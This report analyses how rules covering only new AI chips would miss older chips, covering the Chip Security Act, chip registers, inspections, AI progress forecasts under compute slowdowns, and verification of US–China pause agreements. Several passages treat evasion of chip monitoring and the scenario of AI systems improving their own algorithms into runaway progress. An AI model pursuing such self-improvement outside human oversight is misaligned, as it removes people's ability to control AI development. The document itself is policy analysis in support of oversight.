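The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is the usual example of a boom that left behind useful equipment. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed, partly because they believed internet traffic was doubling every few months when it was doubling about once a year. After the crash, only a few per cent of the fibre in some American networks carried any traffic. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion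 of debt, and a Singaporean company later bought a majority stake for $250 million. New owners could sell capacity cheaply, and streaming video and cloud computing eventually used much of the unused fibre.

AI chips could follow the first part of this story, in which lenders lose their money and the equipment passes to owners who paid little for it. They are much less suited to the second part. Buried fibre lasts for decades, and its owner can multiply its capacity by upgrading the equipment at each end, whereas a chip's peak speed is fixed at the factory. If computing power per watt improves 1.4× a year, new chips will do 5.4 times as much with the same electricity after five years and 29 times as much after ten. Nvidia also eventually stops updating the software for old designs.

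Idle chips therefore lose most of their value unless they are put to use within a few years. The data centre around them, with its grid connection, transformers and cooling, is a closer equivalent to fibre. After a long slump, a company could quickly install new chips at these sites without waiting for a new power line, which can take years. If demand returned after two years, companies might restart the old chips, but after ten they would mostly buy new ones.

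The two booms also differ in how much of the equipment was in use. Much of the fibre never carried traffic before the crash, whereas Oracle's customers were using nearly all of its AI chips in late 2026. A bust now would have to begin with customers giving up capacity they already use, or with chips arriving much faster than new customers.

### Chips that exist and chips in use

In the example of a rule that begins on 1 January 2028, suppose buyers halve their purchases every year and no chips retire. Shipments fall from 60 units in 2027 to 30 in 2028, 15 in 2029 and 7.5 in 2030.

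| Start of year | Shipped in the past year | Stock | Pre-control share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 30 | 130 | 77% |
| 2030 | 15 | 145 | 69% |
| 2031 | 7.5 | 152.5 | 66% |

If shipments kept halving, the new chips would never total more than 60 units, so the pre-control share would never drop below 62.5 per cent. Chip failures would make little difference by the start of 2031, because most of the pre-control chips would then be only three to five years old.

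This is an extreme case. With price-performance improving 1.3× a year, halving shipments each year means cutting chip spending by about 62 per cent a year, to 6 per cent of the 2027 level in 2030. UBS, by contrast, expects total AI spending to rise slightly in 2028. Chip makers would also cut prices long before their sales fell that far, and some buyers would then buy more. The path serves as a lower limit for shipments, alongside the flat and growing paths.

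The shares in the table are shares of total capacity, including chips that are switched off. Suppose customers need only 80 of the 152.5 units at the start of 2031. If owners switch off the least efficient chips first, all 52.5 newer units keep running, along with 27.5 pre-control units. Pre-control chips then make up 34 per cent of the computing power in use but 66 per cent of capacity. In practice the gap would be smaller, because a company that owns only old chips can't switch to newer ones and might win customers by charging less. If owners switched off the same proportion of old and new chips, pre-control chips would make up 66 per cent of both.

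Electricity use or rental records would not show most of the idle chips. Those still in powered racks could be used again quickly, while those in storage would first need a rack and a connection, which could take weeks or months. Only chips that owners scrapped or stripped for parts would be permanently lost.

Idle capacity would also delay new orders after demand recovered. Use could grow 1.9×, from 80 to 152.5 units, before customers filled the existing chips. If use grew 2.5× a year, that would take about eight months, and most of the computing power brought back into use during that time would come from pre-control chips.

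## What a rule on new chips would miss in each case

The hypothetical rule misses the same 100 units on every path, because they all shipped before 1 January 2028. The paths differ in how much computing power ships afterwards and in what owners do with their old chips. The table shows each path at the end of 2030, three years after the rule begins. The paths illustrate how each kind of slowdown works and are not forecasts.

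| Path from 2028 | Stock at the end of 2030, no retirement | Pre-control share, no retirement | Pre-control share, 10% retired each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference path: shipments grow 2.5× a year | 1,563 | 6% | 5% |
| Factory limit: wafers up 22% a year, computing power per wafer up 12% | 447 | 22% | 19% |
| Flat spending, price-performance up 30% a year | 411 | 24% | 20% |
| Flat shipments | 280 | 36% | 31% |
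| Scarce power, old chips stay | 254 | 39% | 25% |
| Scarce power, old chips replaced (original sites only) | 358 | 0% | 0% |
| Bust: purchases halve every year | 153 | 66% | 62% |

In the last column, a tenth of the chips already installed at the start of each year retire during that year, whatever their age. This is about ten times the rate at which chips seem to fail, so most of the retired chips would still work but no longer be profitable to run. After three years, 73 of the 100 pre-control units remain. On most paths their share falls by only a few percentage points, because some of the newer chips retire too.

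Retirement has a much larger effect when power is scarce, because each retired chip frees electricity for a better one. If owners use all the freed power for new chips, the stock reaches 289 units instead of 254, and the pre-control share drops from 39 to 25 per cent. If they leave it unused, the share is 34 per cent.

The growth rate alone therefore doesn't determine how much the rule misses. If owners keep their old chips, those chips make up a similar share of the world's stock whether shipments are flat or power is scarce. But only a power shortage gives owners a strong reason to remove them. If they do, the old chips' share is between zero and 22 per cent, depending on how many of the removed chips run elsewhere.

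A rule on new chips would miss the largest share of capacity in a bust, but many of the old chips may be idle. When financing is scarce, old chips mostly keep running.

Whether a high share is a problem depends on the purpose of the rule. If a government wants to limit the total computing power that lacks safeguards, the rule misses 100 units on every path. If it wants safeguards on most of the world's AI compute, the rule achieves this within three years on the reference path but not in a bust.

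### The cost of starting two years late

Suppose the rule begins on 1 January 2030 instead, so that it also misses the chips shipped in 2028 and 2029.

| Path | Share missed at the end of 2030, rule from 2028 | Share missed at the end of 2030, rule from 2030 | When the later rule catches up with the earlier rule's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference path | 6% | 40% | End of 2032 |
| Flat shipments | 36% | 79% | August 2036 |

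On the reference path, the stock multiplies by the same factor every year, so a two-year delay pushes every result back by two years. On the flat path, the stock grows by 60 units a year, whatever its size. The later rule misses 220 units, and the stock has to reach 616 before those units fall to 36 per cent of it. That takes 6.6 years, compared with three years for the earlier rule.

Retirement would shorten this wait. If every chip ran for exactly six years, then on both paths the last chips not covered by the earlier rule would retire by the start of 2034, and the last not covered by the later rule by the start of 2036. Delaying the rule leaves more units uncovered when growth is fast, adding 525 on the reference path and 120 on the flat one.

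A long public debate before the start date can have a similar effect, because buyers may stock up. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes how this happened with high-bandwidth memory. Western media reported possible US limits on sales to China six months before they took effect in December 2024, which gave the Chinese chip designer Huawei time to build a stockpile. If buyers in the example brought a quarter of their 2028 purchases forward into 2027, the share missed at the end of 2030 would rise from 36 to 41 per cent on the flat path and from 6 to 9 per cent on the reference path. This would require factories to have spare capacity before the deadline.

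### The US Chip Security Act

The closest real counterpart to the example rule is the Chip Security Act, an American bill to help the government detect chip smuggling. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text, although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

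*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in June by Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026), would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a security mechanism that shows whether someone has illegally diverted an advanced AI chip sent abroad. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have allowed only 180 days. If the president signed the amended bill at the end of December 2026, the one-year deadline would fall almost exactly on the example's start date.

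One permitted mechanism is a location check by "ping". A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another computer could answer in its place. Commerce could instead accept regular on-site audits, or statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips.

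The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location checks, or a "kill switch" that could disable a chip remotely. It also exempts chips in the United States. If half of all new chips stayed there, the share outside the law at the end of 2030 would be 53 per cent on the reference path and 68 per cent with flat shipments. When growth is fast, the exemption would therefore leave far more chips outside the law than their age would.

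Unlike the example rule, the law would also apply to some older chips. It covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it would apply to a pre-control chip resold abroad. It also lets Commerce check the location and owner of any covered chip that "has been exported", which could be read to include chips sent abroad before the law.

Stronger safeguards could take much longer. Commerce has up to two years to assess them and, if it finds them appropriate, up to two more to require them. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in the essay *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that they might not begin until four years after enactment. In the example, that would be the end of 2030, when 1,563 units would already have shipped on the reference path and 280 with flat shipments. Commerce could act sooner.

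The government's own costs would be small. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), by the Congressional Budget Office, estimates that writing regulations, handling licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress would require ten employees and $12 million up to 2031. Regular inspections at data centres around the world would cost much more.

The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders also want in the defence bill, would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China but would not affect chips already there. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A rule on who may rent chips can cover chips of any age, provided the government can identify the customer.

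### Lessons from cars and power plants

Economists have long studied rules that apply only to new equipment. In 1982 Howard Gruenspecht examined American emission standards for new cars. The standards made new cars more expensive, which raised demand for used cars and gave owners a reason to delay scrapping them. Because older cars pollute more, a stricter standard could increase total emissions for some years.

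Robert Stavins reviewed such rules, which he called "vintage-differentiated regulation", in 2006. American air-pollution law set stricter standards for new power plants than for existing ones, which gave companies a reason to keep old plants running. A major modification could bring an old plant under the stricter standards, so owners also had a reason to avoid upgrades. The Chip Security Act could have a similar effect abroad, where owners may prefer to keep old chips if a sale would bring them under the law.

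The rule would extend the life of old chips only if it made new ones noticeably less attractive. A location check that runs mostly in software should add little to the price of a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars. A safeguard that slowed the chip down, or that customers distrusted, would have a larger effect.

In the earlier comparison, a new H100 at the spot price cleared about $600 a year more than an old A100 at its lowest rent. A safeguard that added $2,400, or 6 per cent, to the H100's price of $40,000 would cancel this advantage. The advantage would also disappear if customers paid just under 4 per cent less to rent an H100 because it had a tracker. A much better new chip could absorb a larger cost, and AI chips improve far faster than cars do.

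The effect would be strongest when electricity is scarce, because owners then choose between an old chip and a new one for the same place. A costly safeguard could delay refits and leave the pre-control share closer to 39 per cent than to zero. In a factory shortage, buyers would buy every new chip even at a somewhat higher price, so the rule would hardly change shipments unless it also slowed production. With a flat budget, a 5 per cent price rise would cut purchases by about 5 per cent and raise the pre-control share at the end of 2030 from 24 to 25 per cent.

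These figures could understate the effect because of smuggling. A buyer who can't legally get new chips might pay a premium for old ones without a tracker. The rule would then make those chips more valuable to the buyers it is meant to exclude, even if it cost ordinary customers almost nothing.

### Measures for chips already installed

A government that wants to cover the existing stock has several options, and their value depends on what owners do with their chips.

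| Measure | Effect on a pre-control chip | Most useful when | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Records its owner and location | Chips have not yet been resold | Owners who don't report |
| Inspection | Confirms that it is where the register says | Chips stay in place | Chips missing from the register |
| Resale licence | Sets conditions for the next owner | Refits or a bust put chips on the market | Chips that never change hands |
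| Software update | Adds monitoring or location checks | The chip has a secure identity | Old designs and owners who refuse |
| Buy-back | Removes it from use | Chips are cheap | Cost |

Registration makes the other measures easier. Once a register exists, inspectors can check a large site by choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips. If a fraction f of the registered chips has gone, the chance of finding at least one missing among n chips is

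chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of a site's chips are missing, a check of 300 chips has a 95 per cent chance of detecting this, whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. This works only if the owner can't prepare for the visit. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act because it mentions "periodic" audits but doesn't require random or short-notice ones, so owners could move evidence before the inspectors arrive. Rehman also objects to the Act making the register of exported chips optional, since the register could later help states verify a treaty.

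Software can reach many chips that a change in hardware would miss. In May 2026 Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence, a free service that monitors the chips in a customer's data centres. The customer installs a program on each server, and the program sends Nvidia information about the chips. On newer chips the service can also check for tampering, a process called attestation. The chip signs a record of its firmware and settings with a built-in key, and Nvidia compares the record with the expected values.

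The service covers Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but attestation works only on the last two. Nvidia doesn't list the A100's generation. This gap will matter less by 2028. If the stock grows 2.5× a year until then, about 94 per cent of it will have shipped since the start of 2025, when sales of Blackwell took off. Some of those chips are Hoppers or come from other makers, but most of Nvidia's pre-control chips should support attestation.

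Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool cannot compel an owner to do anything. Nvidia originally described it as optional and said it could read data but not change how a chip runs. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it was then monitoring more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia had shipped 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, so the tool covered less than 2 per cent of even that earlier total. Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

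Nvidia could provide updates and repairs only to chip owners who use the program, but similar restrictions in chipmaking show the risks of cutting off support. The US controls of October 2022 made American toolmakers withdraw their engineers from China's advanced chip factories. Japan and the Netherlands had not imposed their own service bans by early 2025. According to Goujon and colleagues, Japanese and Dutch companies argued that Chinese engineers would take over the work and that toolmakers would know less about how customers used the machines. A chip owner cut off from support could likewise keep running an old version of the software, and Nvidia would know less about those chips than before.

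Resale licences would cover few chips if finance or factory capacity were short, because most owners would keep what they have. They would be more useful if power were scarce, since a third of the original chips leave their sites each year in the refit example. A licence could require the buyer to register the chips and install monitoring software. But if licences were too hard to get, owners might leave old chips in place and postpone the refit.

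Buy-back is the only measure in the table that reduces the number of old chips, but it would be expensive in good times. An A100 at the lowest rent in the earlier example clears $2,794 in the first year. If rents fall 18 per cent a year, it clears about $5,200 in total before it stops making money, so the owner would ask for roughly that much. In a bust, the same chip might rent for 20 cents an hour during 40 per cent of the year. If its space were already paid for, it would bring in about $530 a year after electricity, or $1,600 over three years. Old chips would therefore be cheapest to buy in a bust, which is also when a rule on new chips misses most.

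Even so, a government could hardly buy all of them. If 2027 shipments reach 81 million H100e, as in the earlier factory estimate, the 100 units installed at the start of 2028 equal 135 million H100e. Buying them at an assumed $5,000 per H100e would cost $675 billion, almost half of UBS's forecast for AI capital spending in 2027. A limited programme could start with chips that inspectors can't easily monitor. When power is scarce, the payments would also help fund refits, since sellers could install chips covered by the rule in the space this frees.

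### A few companies own most of the stock

Counting existing chips is easier because a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. These five companies already keep records of their equipment for accounting and maintenance, so a register could start from those.

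If the five still owned 71 of the 100 pre-control units at the start of 2028 and registered them all, the other 29 would be unregistered. At the end of 2030 those 29 would make up 2 per cent of the stock on the reference path, 10 per cent with flat shipments and 19 per cent in a bust. Registration alone wouldn't add safeguards to the 71 registered units, but governments would know where to find them.

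The remaining owners are harder to count and may matter most for smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added it to a list of companies under export restrictions, Lau and colleagues report. Nvidia's new software requirement is aimed at smaller cloud companies like Megaspeed.

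Ownership could also become less concentrated. If hyperscalers sell the chips they remove in refits, or liquidators sell those of failed neoclouds, old chips will pass to many smaller owners. Starting a register before these sales would make it possible to track each chip to its new owner, rather than having to find the chips afterwards.

### The limits on installed compute in 2025

The United States once adopted a rule that counted old chips as well as new ones. The Biden administration published this rule, the AI Diffusion rule, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May, days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. The rule divided the world into 18 close allies, a large middle group, and countries such as China and Russia that could get no advanced chips.

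American cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build in the middle group. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that they would have had to keep at least half of their total AI compute in the United States and at least 75 per cent in the United States and the allied countries together. They could have placed no more than 7 per cent in any one country in the middle group. They would also have had to report where they installed chips, keep records and follow set procedures for disposal.

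These limits applied to a company's whole installed base, so how hard they were to meet would have depended on how fast that base grew. A company with 10 per cent of its compute in one middle-group country, and adding no chips there, would have to increase its total by 43 per cent to bring that country's share down to 7 per cent. This would take less than five months if its stock grew 2.5× a year, but 16 months at 1.3×. With no growth, it would have to move three of every ten chips in that country elsewhere. Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, was likely to exceed the 7 per cent limit, according to CSIS.

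The same rule also capped each middle-group country's imports of new advanced chips at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, not counting small orders and purchases by authorised companies. CSIS pointed out that this cap would soon cover only about 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300s. The allowance would also have shrunk as a share of the world's computing power, from 0.7 per cent of the total shipped by the end of 2024 to about 0.12 per cent of the total reached by the autumn of 2026. If the world total had grown 1.3× a year, the share would still have been more than 0.4 per cent.

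## What older chips can do when the frontier slows

The pre-control share measures how much of the world's AI compute a rule misses, not what anyone could do with that compute. Three years into the example, the same 100 units are 6 per cent of the stock on the reference path and 36 per cent with flat shipments, but they can do the same calculations in both cases. The danger they pose depends on how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model and on how many old chips one group can bring together.

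### Old chips and leading training runs

Developers have increased the computation behind the most notable AI models 4.1× a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They did so mainly by building larger systems, which by 2025 had more than 100,000 chips. The chips planned for OpenAI's Abilene site equal about 1.1 million H100e. If the 100 pre-control units equal 135 million H100e, as in the buy-back estimate, they match the computing power of about 120 such sites.

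That number falls quickly as leading systems grow. The capacity of the largest data centre has been growing 3.3× a year. In the table, no chips are retired, and a system the size of Abilene at the end of 2026 grows at that rate through 2027. It then either keeps growing as fast or slows to 1.4× a year, the rate Nesov expects if budgets stop rising.

| End of year | Leading system, 3.3× growth (million H100e) | Such systems the pre-control stock could match | Leading system, 1.4× growth (million H100e) | Such systems the pre-control stock could match |
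|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.6 | 37 | 3.6 | 37 |
| 2028 | 12 | 11 | 5.1 | 27 |
| 2029 | 40 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 2030 | 130 | 1.0 | 10 | 14 |

A smaller system can still complete a large training run if it runs for longer. Suppose a developer has a leading system at the end of 2027 that finishes a leading run in three months, and never adds a chip. If the compute used in leading runs grows 3.3× a year, that system would need nine years to complete a leading run at the end of 2030, which is longer than many of its chips would last. At 1.4× growth, it would need about eight months. A developer might accept that delay, so slower growth could keep chips useful for frontier training for longer.

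Nobody could gather the whole pre-control stock, because it is spread across many owners and places. Scattered chips are also much harder to use together, because chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. The amount of compute smuggled is a better guide to how much could escape official control. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute.

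If one developer could combine those 660,000 H100e, it would have about 60 per cent of the computing power planned for Abilene. By the end of 2030, that would be 0.5 per cent of a leading system's computing power in the fast case and 7 per cent in the slow one. The smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, so any single developer's percentages would be lower.

Slower growth keeps old chips closer to the frontier. It probably also makes the frontier less advanced than it would otherwise be, and the risk from old chips depends on both effects.

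### A model of slower compute growth

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their abilities by "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon for software tasks at 50 per cent reliability doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model begins with

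time horizon = F(A × C)

where C is the computation used to train a model, A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply its effect, and F is an unknown function. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Here E is the computation spent on experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. More experiments speed up progress, but improvements get harder to find as A rises. A can grow at a steady rate only if A^β rises as fast as E^λ, so A's growth rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that A's growth would come close to this rate within months.

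Now let s be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training computation rises by 1 per cent. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a developer's compute, then

growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where all growth rates are logarithmic. Both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that s was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon. OpenAI's compute for research and training had grown at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, about 3.3× a year. If its growth slowed to 1.4× a year, the time horizon would double about every 25 months instead of every seven.

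Whitfill and colleagues tested whether s is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in their time horizons mostly reflect training computation. A single value of s explained 91 per cent of the variation in time horizon within the groups they compared, and 95 per cent after they adjusted for how efficiently developers had used the computation. Gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The test is fairly weak because they compared only two families and estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

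The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–2030 rate and that computation per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI would complete one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80 per cent reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the past trend.

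The delay is longer at 80 per cent reliability because AI reaches that level later. A slowdown in 2028 has little effect on an early milestone because compute grows quickly for most of the time before it, but a late milestone still needs most of the remaining progress when the slowdown begins. The delays are longer if the gains from compute also shrink as models get larger. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, AI reaches one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability seven years late instead of two.

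### Where the model could fail

The model rules out runaway progress from software alone because it assumes that compute is the only input to better algorithms. Many researchers worry that such progress could happen, with AI systems taking over AI research and improving their own algorithms faster and faster without new chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their results would stop applying once such a process began.

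They also tried a version in which human researchers contribute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving the growth of compute cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But AI systems could add research labour much faster than hiring can. On the same parameters, if compute grew only 1.4× a year, the time horizon would grow at 40 per cent of its former rate with staff growth of 1.6×, and at nearly 80 per cent if research labour grew 5×. AI systems doing research need chips too, so growth of 5× would also require them to become much more efficient.

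Measurements from 2026 fit the simple model poorly. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 17× a year. Under the model, compute would have had to grow about as fast. Even in November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing only 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80 per cent time horizon, still much faster than the original trend.

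Either compute now brings larger gains than before, or something else, such as help from AI with research, contributes more than it does in the model. Either way, a slowdown in compute could delay AI progress by less than seven years. But the new data don't show how AI progress responds to a slowdown, because compute was still growing fast when METR collected them.

Faster progress would also bring more milestones before the slowdown. In May 2026 METR estimated the 50 per cent time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working month of 160 hours is ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings, which would take 10 to 14 months at the two doubling times from 2026. AI would then reach one-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2027, before the forecast slowdown begins. The 80 per cent milestone would come later and could still be delayed. METR considers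 measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it would need harder tasks to confirm either date.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

A fixed set of chips can train better models each year because algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply the effect of training computation by about 3.5 each year. At that rate, the pre-control chips could train a model at the end of 2030 that would have needed 43 times as much computation at the start of 2028. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.9 to 37. Old chips may gain less than new ones, because some improvements depend on 4-bit calculation or software updates that old designs lack.

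If algorithms are public, older chips come closer to any fixed level of ability, but they don't catch up with the frontier because leading developers benefit too. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay about a proposed agreement between the United States and China, warns that models which need a data centre the size of a city today may later need only a university's equipment. States could then no longer check whether others were complying, because anyone could hide a few machines.

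A thousandfold improvement in algorithms would let about 1,100 H100e do the work of the Abilene system in the same time. This would take five and a half years at 3.5× a year, or about ten years at the lower end of the confidence interval. The model implies that if compute grew 1.4× a year instead of 3.3×, algorithmic progress would slow in proportion. Algorithms would then improve only about 1.4× a year, and the thousandfold improvement would take almost 20 years.

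Slower growth therefore has opposite effects on two kinds of risk. Some dangers depend on how an attacker's AI compares with the defender's, as when one system looks for security flaws that another is trying to repair. Slower growth makes old chips matter more in these contests, because the defender's advantage in computing power grows less. Other dangers begin once a model can do a particular thing, such as help design a biological weapon. Old chips reach that level later if slower growth in compute also slows progress in algorithms.

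### How long two states can keep a pause

States could also agree to pause AI development while the world's chip stock keeps growing. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models such a pause between a leading state and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Each has an incentive to resume development in secret, so the agreement lasts only if the other can discover this and respond in time.

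The follower progresses by doing its own research and by learning from the leader. At the start, learning from the leader provides 81 per cent of its progress, but the follower has less to learn as the gap closes. A follower that broke the agreement on the first day would therefore need 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag.

During the pause, the gap in AI capability stays the same, but both sides keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. A secret project that starts later begins with more chips and catches up sooner, which leaves the leader less time to respond. If it started 24 months into the pause, the follower would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

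Gan then calculates how much monitoring is necessary to deter cheating. In his example, a shared pause is worth 2.5 to each state and an open race 1.0. A secret advance is worth 3.2 if the other side doesn't discover it in time. If it does, it resumes development as well and the cheater gets only the 1.0 of a race. Let q be the chance that the cheating stays hidden for long enough. Cheating doesn't pay if

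1.0 + q × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5

so q must be no higher than about 68 per cent. Inspectors need only a 32 per cent chance of discovering the secret project in time. That is enough to deter a state that weighs its average gain, but a state that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

The less time inspectors have, the more they must spend to keep that 32 per cent chance. If they make m discoveries a month on average and have w months, then q = e^(−m × w), so m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w. Monitoring costs each state 27 × m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most 0.0556, or one discovery every 18 months. Inspectors therefore need at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

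| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Longest average time to discovery that still deters cheating (months) | Are both states willing to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | No |

The states would willingly cooperate until month 18.9, after which the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months. If compute doubled every three months, they would cooperate only until month 10.9. Slower growth extends this period because each month of the pause adds less to what a secret project could use. Gan also finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen its initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months.

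Doubling every six months is 4× growth a year, faster than the 2.6× Epoch AI found in November 2026. A pause could slow growth further, because companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to develop better AI. Gan treats growth in compute as given and leaves this effect out.

The calibration is illustrative, as Gan emphasises. He chose the values of cooperation and cheating himself, and several other inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Small changes move the result a long way:

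| Change to the example | Last month of willing cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 10.9 |
| The states are equals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both states do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

It is also unclear how much the follower would gain from a secret advance. In Gan's calibration, even a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still reach the final stage of AI development first, so the follower would have to profit from a temporary lead. The argument that the window shrinks is more convincing than the 18.9-month figure, because it requires only that a secret project can use the growing supply of chips.

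A state could get those chips by taking over data centres it had already declared, but inspectors would probably notice. A project that relied only on hidden old chips would have no such growth. Its advantage would have to come from algorithms or staying hidden for a long time.

### Uncounted chips in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an agreement of this kind, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of its six authors, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

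Plan A covers existing chips as well as new ones. The two governments take joint control of new supply, trace old chips through sales records and visits to large sites, and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A secret project with the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to set off runaway AI progress. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argues that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

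The smuggling estimates suggest that 1.5 per cent may be too optimistic. The median estimate of 660,000 H100e is 3.3 per cent of the roughly 20 million shipped worldwide by the end of 2025. Many of the smuggled chips may be in large Chinese data centres, where inspectors could find them if China cooperated. But the estimates show that sales records can fail to account for more than 1.5 per cent of the stock even before a government tries to hide chips from an agreement.

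When growth slows, chips hidden from a count keep a larger share of the stock, and a secret project that uses them stays closer to the lawful ones. Suppose a count on 1 January 2028 misses 1.5 of the example's 100 units, or about 2 million H100e. At the end of 2030, these chips make up 0.1 per cent of the stock on the reference path, 0.5 per cent with flat shipments and 1 per cent in a bust. They have about 1.6 per cent of the computing power of a leading system if that system has grown 3.3× a year, and 20 per cent if its growth has slowed to 1.4× a year.

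Flat shipments also make the inspectors' work easier, because they have to track only 180 units of new chips over the three years, compared with 1,463 on the reference path. If the agreement required new monitoring equipment in every data centre, slower construction would give engineers more time to test and install it.

Slower growth would also make it less dangerous if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo worries that the two sides would then race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they had at the start. If no chips are retired, the stock takes 2.5 years to grow tenfold at 2.5× a year, but 15 years if shipments stay flat. To limit the danger, Plan A would have the parties respond to a collapse by destroying the data centres built after the agreement.

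Slower growth makes the hidden share of chips larger, but it doesn't give a secret project any more chips. If algorithms also improve more slowly, the project needs longer than the decade or more that the AI Futures Project expects. For an agreement that counts old chips, that extra time probably matters more than the larger hidden share. This could change if AI systems can improve algorithms without more compute. Hidden chips would then become more useful every year even if shipments stayed flat, and inspectors would gain much less time.

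Slower growth helps less when a rule covers only new chips, because nobody would be looking for the old ones. A government could use the delay to start a chip register or negotiate an agreement like Plan A. Otherwise, owners could keep using the old chips without safeguards for as long as they ran.
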